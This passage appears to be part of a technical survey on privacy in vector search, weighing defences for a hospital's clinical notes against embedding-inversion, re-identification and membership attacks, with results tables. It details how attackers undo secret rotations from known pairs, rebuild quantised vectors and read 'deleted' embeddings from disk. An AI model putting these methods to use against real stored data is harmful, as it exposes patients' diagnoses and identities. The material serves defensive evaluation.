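| Collection | Topics | Always guessing the commonest topic | Attack using topic frequencies | Attack knowing 1% of topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 45.1% | 66.9% | 84.3% |
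| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 31.8% | 36.1% | 64.9% |
| MedMCQA | 21 | 9.6% | 7.3% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 27.8% |

Topic frequencies alone were useless for the medical questions, because many topics are about equally common. Knowing the topics of 1% of records helped much more. Even a simple algorithm can exploit the leak, since copying the topic of the most closely linked known record gave the correct topic for 79.8% of the news articles.

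Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on Quiver, an open-source vector database with this kind of encryption. At the highest noise level, searches found only 69% to 77% of the correct top 100 records, but the attack with known topics lost less than one percentage point. Replacing the identifiers with fixed codes wouldn't help, because the attack depends only on recognising when the same record appears again.

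The encrypted embeddings may also be open to inversion. In the researchers' simulation of the method, the noise at the highest setting moves an embedding of length 1 by about 0.4, or roughly 0.014 for each of 768 numbers. A server could remove the secret multiplier by rescaling every embedding to length 1, which would leave noise within the range that the DAEI attack partly overcame. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, and a scheme that also scrambled the embeddings in other ways would be harder to attack.

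### Shadow queries

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a search system that doesn't store document embeddings. For each document, a language model writes ten searches that should find it. The system stores the embeddings of these "shadow queries" in random order, and a separate table records which document each belongs to. When the embedding of a real query is close to that of a shadow query, the system returns the corresponding document.

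This is meant to hide the documents' text from anyone who hosts or steals the vector database. It has no security proof, and it doesn't hide the user's query, because the database still receives the query's embedding.

The researchers attacked it with vec2text on documents cut to 32 tokens, from ten public collections. They measured success with ROUGE-1, which scores the word overlap between the recovered and original texts from 0 to 1. The average was 0.91 without a defence, about 0.40 with noise of 0.01, and 0.27 with shadow queries. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for the ten embeddings that belonged together, invert each, and ask a language model to reconstruct the document from the results. That raised the average to 0.34, and to 0.45 on the worst collection.

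These scores may understate the risk to the people in a document. A shadow query is a short summary of something important in the text. One shadow query for a paper on blood cancer was "Does TSPAN7 overexpression reduce tumor burden in multiple myeloma?", which reveals much of what the paper is about. One for the beekeeper's note might be "beekeeper taking lithium for bipolar disorder". It would share few words with the full note, but an attacker who recovered it would learn the beekeeper's diagnosis and medication. In the tests, a document's ten shadow queries together contained 48% to 80% of its tokens, depending on the collection.

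The database holds ten times as many embeddings, which take up about 3.1 gigabytes instead of 0.31 for the hospital's 100,000 notes. A language model must also read every note in plain text, so the hospital would have to run the model itself or trust another company with the notes. Feng and colleagues used a model with 32 billion parameters but don't report running times. Search quality changed little on most collections. In the worst case, a collection that matches arguments with counterarguments, the share of relevant documents in the top ten fell from 66% to 55%. On the one collection of full-length documents tested, the method gave better results than ordinary embeddings, but the researchers didn't test inversion at that length.

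### The 2021 survey's advice

Sousa and colleagues recommended searchable encryption and multi-party computation for ad-hoc search. Searchable encryption protects well against a thief who copies the server's disks, since the index is unreadable without the key. It is weaker against the company that runs the server, which can watch searches for years and may learn which notes mention common illnesses and drugs. It also doesn't normally rank results, which is the central task of ad-hoc search. Multi-party computation can rank results and hide more, but the hospital must pay for much more computing and find at least two operators that won't collude.

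For a collection as small as the hospital's, Xu and colleagues' downloaded index looks like a better choice than either, if everyone who searches is allowed to see all the notes. If each of the 100,000 notes contains about 20 different words, the index has 2 million entries. Even at ten bytes each, that is only 20 megabytes, which a doctor's computer could download once at the start of the day.

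## Defences that rest on testing alone

A hospital with an ordinary search engine can remove names from its notes, alter their embeddings, or restrict who may search them. These measures need less computation than encrypted search, but none has a proven limit on what an attacker can learn. The only evidence that they work is that particular attacks did badly against them in tests.

### Removing identifiers before indexing

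Some software deletes names, addresses and numbers from a text before the search engine processes it. This can help against all five attackers, because a word that never enters the index can't leak from it. Much of the benefit disappears if the original notes stay on the same server, where an operator or thief could read them.

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 such tools on texts about invented people. They drew details such as birth date, occupation and state of residence from US census data to estimate how many Americans shared each combination. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote medical conversations, chatbot sessions and meeting transcripts that conveyed five of these details, usually with one direct identifier such as a phone number. After a tool had cleaned a text, GPT-4.1 tried to recover what was missing. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered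 the direct identifier, or if the other details gave it a better than one-in-five chance of picking the right person out of the US population.

| Tool | Details stated plainly | Details written in unusual ways | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Scrubadub | 37% | 89% | 29% |
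| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

The figures in the last column are low mostly because the attacker could identify only 32% of people from those texts before any cleaning. The average tool lowered that by only four percentage points.

The tools usually found direct identifiers written in plain form. In a separate test with one direct identifier per text, the best of four tools missed 1% and the worst missed 33%. Most of the remaining risk came from combinations of ordinary details. For example, a tool might delete the beekeeper's name but leave the word "beekeeper". In texts with no direct identifiers, re-identification after cleaning with Presidio reached 60%.

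A tool can remove such details if it knows what to look for. One method has a language model repeatedly attack and rewrite the text. It cut re-identification to 2% for plainly stated details when the researchers gave it the exact list of 15 kinds of detail in the test, but only to 44% when they gave it five. A hospital can't list everything a neighbour might know, and each deletion makes notes harder to find. Azure had the lowest average for stated details partly because it also deleted harmless words.

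The percentages would be lower for a random sample of people, because Krčo and colleagues chose people whose five details almost certainly singled them out. Presidio's rate rose from 48% in English to 88% in Spanish on a smaller set of texts, while Azure and GPT-4.1 did about equally well in both languages.

### Training the encoder to hide information

In adversarial training, engineers train an encoder alongside a second network that tries to extract what the encoder should hide. Song and Raghunathan applied this to encoders that learn to match neighbouring sentences. The encoder adjusts itself to reduce

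loss = −log P(correct neighbouring sentence) + λ × log P(adversary's correct answer)

The first term falls as the encoder gets better at its main task. The second rises as the adversary gets better at recovering the sentence's words or identifying its author, which penalises the encoder for revealing them. A larger λ puts more weight on privacy. The adversary keeps training to improve its predictions.

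This reduced the success of inversion by about 30% and of author identification by about 80%. Hiding the author barely affected accuracy on four text-classification tasks, but hiding the words reduced it more. This conflict between privacy and accuracy may be worse in a search engine, which must detect that a note mentions lithium to find it, but Song and Raghunathan didn't measure ranking. A 30% reduction also leaves most of the leak, since an attack that scored 0.55 would still score about 0.38.

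The method is meant for embeddings that someone has stolen or downloaded, and it does not protect readable text stored beside them. It also trains the encoder to defeat one particular adversary. Once the encoder is finished, a thief can train a different network on its output. Song and Raghunathan's author-identification attackers had 10 or 50 labelled sentences per author, and a thief with thousands might do better. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* reports that a new classifier found traces of race in a model trained to hide it, though in a different vector.

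### Secret transformations

Zhuang and colleagues proposed changing every embedding in a secret way that leaves the ranking intact. In their test, they multiplied all document and query embeddings by −2.6. This makes each dot product (−2.6)² = 6.76 times as large, so the ranking stays the same. Vec2text exactly recovered 54.6% of passages from the unaltered embeddings but none from the altered ones.

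The attack failed because it did not account for the embeddings having been multiplied by −2.6. A thief who knows the true embedding of one stored text can find this factor by dividing the stolen vector by the true one. Without such a text, the thief could estimate the factor's size by comparing the typical length of the stolen vectors with that of the encoder's normal output, then try both signs.

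A secret rotation is harder to undo. In two dimensions, a rotation by an angle θ moves the point (x, y) to

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

For an angle of about 53°, the cosine is 0.6 and the sine is 0.8:

| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Beekeeper's note | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Another note | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

The query's dot product with the beekeeper's note is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 before the rotation and 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 after it. Its dot product with the other note is 0 both times. The dot product depends only on the vectors' lengths and the angle between them, and a rotation doesn't change either.

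If the thief knows that the other note's true embedding is (0, 1), comparing it with the stored (−0.8, 0.6) gives the angle, and the thief can turn every other vector back. With more dimensions the thief needs more pairs. Given true embeddings a₁ to aₘ and their stored versions b₁ to bₘ, a standard calculation finds the rotation R that minimises

|Ra₁ − b₁|² + … + |Raₘ − bₘ|²

In *SHARD*, Kurilenko (2026) ran this attack on 192-dimensional embeddings. After estimating the rotation, the attacker tried to match each protected vector to its document among 10,000 whose true embeddings were known.

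| Known pairs | Cosine similarity of recovered and true vectors | Right document ranked first | Right document in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 0.38 | 72.2% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 0.62 | 100% | 100% |
| 192 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

Matching works only for documents the attacker already has, so with 50 pairs the attack mainly reveals which known texts are in the collection. With 192 pairs, the attacker can recover the original vectors and invert them as if there had been no rotation. A customer of a shared index could get the pairs from their own documents. ALGEN doesn't need a separate step to undo the rotation, because the table that converts the victim's embeddings into the attacker's can also reverse it.

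The key can also leak. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) rotated 500 embeddings of Wikipedia texts and attacked them with vec2text. The rotation lowered the attack's ROUGE-L score from 0.207 to 0.073. The score rose to 0.215 when the attacker was assumed to have read the key from the server's configuration files and reversed the rotation. A secret rotation can therefore stop a thief who has the vectors but neither the key nor any matching texts. It can also hinder the server's operator, only if the hospital keeps the key and rotates queries on its own computers.

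### Rounding and shortening the vectors

Operators often round embeddings to save space, which also removes detail an attacker might use. Seputis and colleagues rounded each number to eight bits and measured both ranking quality (nDCG) and vec2text's BLEU score on five public collections.

| Collection | Ranking quality: original | Ranking quality: rounded | BLEU: original | BLEU: rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
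| ArguAna | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| FiQA | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| NFCorpus | 0.246 | 0.245 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Quora | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| SciFact | 0.261 | 0.256 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

Rounding the embeddings hardly changed search, but it made the vec2text attack much weaker on every collection except Quora's short questions. However, vec2text had been trained on unrounded embeddings. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that eight-bit rounding had a much smaller effect, lowering ROUGE-L from 0.207 to 0.193. Their texts were up to 512 characters long, and even without rounding the attack recovered little more than the gist, which probably survives rounding better than exact wording does.

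They also reduced each number to a single bit, which kept about 37% of the recoverable signal, compared with about 90% at eight bits. These percentages count only the attack's score above a baseline of about 0.073, which is what Vec2text scored in their tests when the embeddings contained almost nothing but noise, since it writes fluent English even then. They report that the attack kept 59% of its score at one bit, but that figure overstates the leak because it includes the baseline.

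Product quantisation saves more space by cutting a vector into short pieces and replacing each with the closest entry in a shared list. Kurilenko rebuilt vectors of 192 numbers from codes of 48 bytes. The rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to the originals and kept 67% of their ten nearest neighbours. An attacker could therefore rebuild the vectors and then try to invert them.

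Shortening vectors has a clearer drawback. When Zhuang and colleagues cut embeddings from 768 numbers to 256, exact recovery fell to 5.9%, but the word-overlap score fell only from 0.91 to 0.60, so the attack still recovered many of the words in a passage. When Kurilenko kept half the numbers in each vector, ranking quality across ten search tests fell by between almost nothing and 0.053. Both defences can make a thief's work harder, but neither protects against someone who uses the search box or reads the original notes.

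### Learned codes and multiple keys

Newer defences are designed to keep the information that search needs and remove or scramble the rest. STEER, from *Transform Before You Query* (2025), learns to convert a user's query embedding into a form that the provider's index can search. *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* trains an encoder to produce a 256-bit code that selects a shortlist of documents, which the system then ranks using encrypted queries. Kurilenko's SHARD leaves the first part of each document vector readable and rotates the rest, using a different key for each group of similar documents.

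| Defence | Protects | Search quality | Attack result |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEER | Queries | About 1% fewer relevant documents in the first 300 | vec2text's BLEU fell from 0.52 to 0.03 or less |
| 256-bit code, without added noise | Queries | 98.8% to 100% of normal ranking quality with a shortlist of 500 | Author identification fell from 0.39 to 0.22 |
| SHARD | Documents | Ranking quality lower by at most 0.009 | vec2text's word overlap fell from 0.67 to 0.24 |

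STEER and the 256-bit code protect search users from the company that runs the search. Neither would help the beekeeper if someone stole the company's index, which still contains full document embeddings in the system that uses the 256-bit code.

SHARD protects documents, and Kurilenko tested it against attackers with known pairs. With one key for the whole collection, 32 pairs were enough to match at least 90% of records. With 256 groups and keys, it took 8,192 pairs spread across the collection. But an attacker interested in one group needs only about 32 to 36 pairs from that group. Since similar documents share a group, a customer targeting psychiatric notes might get those pairs by filing a few dozen such notes. With a longer readable part, even eight pairs restored much of vec2text's success. Kurilenko therefore describes SHARD as a way to contain leaks and does not claim that it guarantees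 privacy.

### Access rules and query limits

Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored embeddings the same kind of access controls and retention rules as the texts they came from. If only psychiatric staff may open certain notes, only they should be able to search or export those notes' embeddings.

A separate index for each customer stops one clinic from learning about another's notes through shared document frequencies or missing results. It also limits the damage if a thief steals one clinic's password. It doesn't protect against a thief who copies every index, or against the company that runs them. If clinics must share an index, the service can prevent leaks between them by checking permissions before it chooses the nearest documents and by taking document frequencies from public text.

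Query limits work best against bulk guessing. If each account gets 200 searches a day, testing a million possible card numbers takes more than 13 years. But a neighbour who wants to know whether one unusual surname is in a shared index may need only a few searches, and the shortest membership attack described earlier uses five queries. A limit low enough to stop either would also stop a doctor from working. An attacker can also get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts, a problem that *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* explicitly leaves out of its security claims. Nor do limits slow a thief who runs a public encoder at home.

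### Deleted notes that stay on disk

When a patient asks the hospital to delete a note, the search system may only hide it. Many vector databases link each embedding to its neighbours in a graph. Removing an embedding would break those links, so the database marks it as deleted and leaves it out of the results.

Chakraborttii and colleagues stored 5,000 Wikipedia texts in ChromaDB, a widely used vector database, and deleted 500 through its normal interface. The database no longer returned them, but the researchers read all 500 embeddings, essentially unchanged, from the file on disk. The graph index they tested in FAISS, a search library, had no delete function. A third system, Weaviate, took up more disk space after the deletion, which suggests that it kept the vectors too, but the researchers couldn't read its file format to check.

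The researchers repeated the Vec2text attack on deleted embeddings of 1,000 invented clinical records. It recovered 49.9% of last names and 28.0% of diagnoses, but only 3.4% of drugs and no dates of birth. It recovered almost nothing from 100 real intensive-care notes until the researchers trained it on medical text, and even then it did poorly on the full set. But a thief could keep the file and try a better attack later, while the hospital believes the note is gone.

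As a remedy, Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted the deleted embeddings and destroyed the key, which reduced recovery to zero. They argue that this is better than rebuilding the index, because a thief may have copied the file before the rebuild. The comparison is unfair because they encrypted the embeddings at the time of deletion, so an earlier copy would also contain readable embeddings. Destroying the key protects old backups only if the system encrypted the embeddings before making the backups. The key must also be gone, and the researchers warn that an ordinary database deletion can leave it recoverable on disk.

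To delete the note properly, the hospital has to remove its text, word-index entries and embedding from backups as well as from the live system. This protects against anyone who later steals the data or gains control of the server, but it can't remove copies that other people have already downloaded.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Most of the promising results above come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence. The secret multiplier defeated a vec2text model trained on unmultiplied embeddings, and eight-bit rounding weakened one trained on unrounded embeddings. Seputis and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about the rounding could train on rounded embeddings or try to restore the lost detail. *TextCrafter* (2025), which proposes calibrated noise, defines privacy as a drop in the score of an attacker's decoder. A defence can meet that definition for one decoder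 but fail against another trained on protected embeddings.

Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its key. That assumption also suits search systems, because many of these defences are published, often with their code. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) consider such an attacker in *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion*, which presents Eguard, a network that converts embeddings into protected ones. The attacker has a copy of the network, runs other texts through it, and trains a new inversion model on the results. The researchers report that Eguard protected more than 95% of tokens from inversion and also held up against this attacker. In a 25-word note, the other 5% is about one word, which could be a sensitive one such as "lithium".

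Retraining an old attack may still not be enough to test a defence. When Zhuang and colleagues retrained vec2text on noisy embeddings, its BLEU score rose only from 0.13 to 0.21, and they concluded that the defence still worked. But Wang and colleagues later designed an attack for noisy embeddings that scored 0.49 on another encoder, where a retrained vec2text scored 0.19. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) also found that the ZSinvert attack kept working at noise levels low enough for search to work.

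Research on images provides a good example of how to test defences. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) compares nine published defences, three general training methods and an undefended model on pictures of faces. It tests each against one standard attack and two versions adapted to overcome defences, on two datasets and two network designs, for a total of 156 combinations. The undefended model is essential for telling whether an attack fails because the defence works or because the attack is weak.

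A hospital could test its own system in a similar way:

1. Write invented notes containing names, villages, drugs and diagnoses, and protect them exactly like real ones.
2. Give the attackers the encoder and a full description of the defence, and withhold only the secret key. Repeat the test with no known pairs, then with 10, 100 and 1,000.
3. Retrain existing attacks on protected embeddings, and let the testers design new ones. Include classifiers that look only for a diagnosis or an author.
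4. Run the same attacks on unprotected embeddings and on random vectors. When Chakraborttii and colleagues gave vec2text 200 random vectors, 42% of its outputs contained a person's name, but none was the name of anyone in the test data.
5. Count recovered names, drugs and diagnoses separately, and report the worst results as well as the average.
6. Measure search quality with the same protected embeddings and settings.

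Zhuang and colleagues needed about five days on one high-end graphics processor to retrain vec2text for each encoder. Such a test is slow for researchers comparing a dozen defences, but a thief with one stolen index has to retrain vec2text only once.
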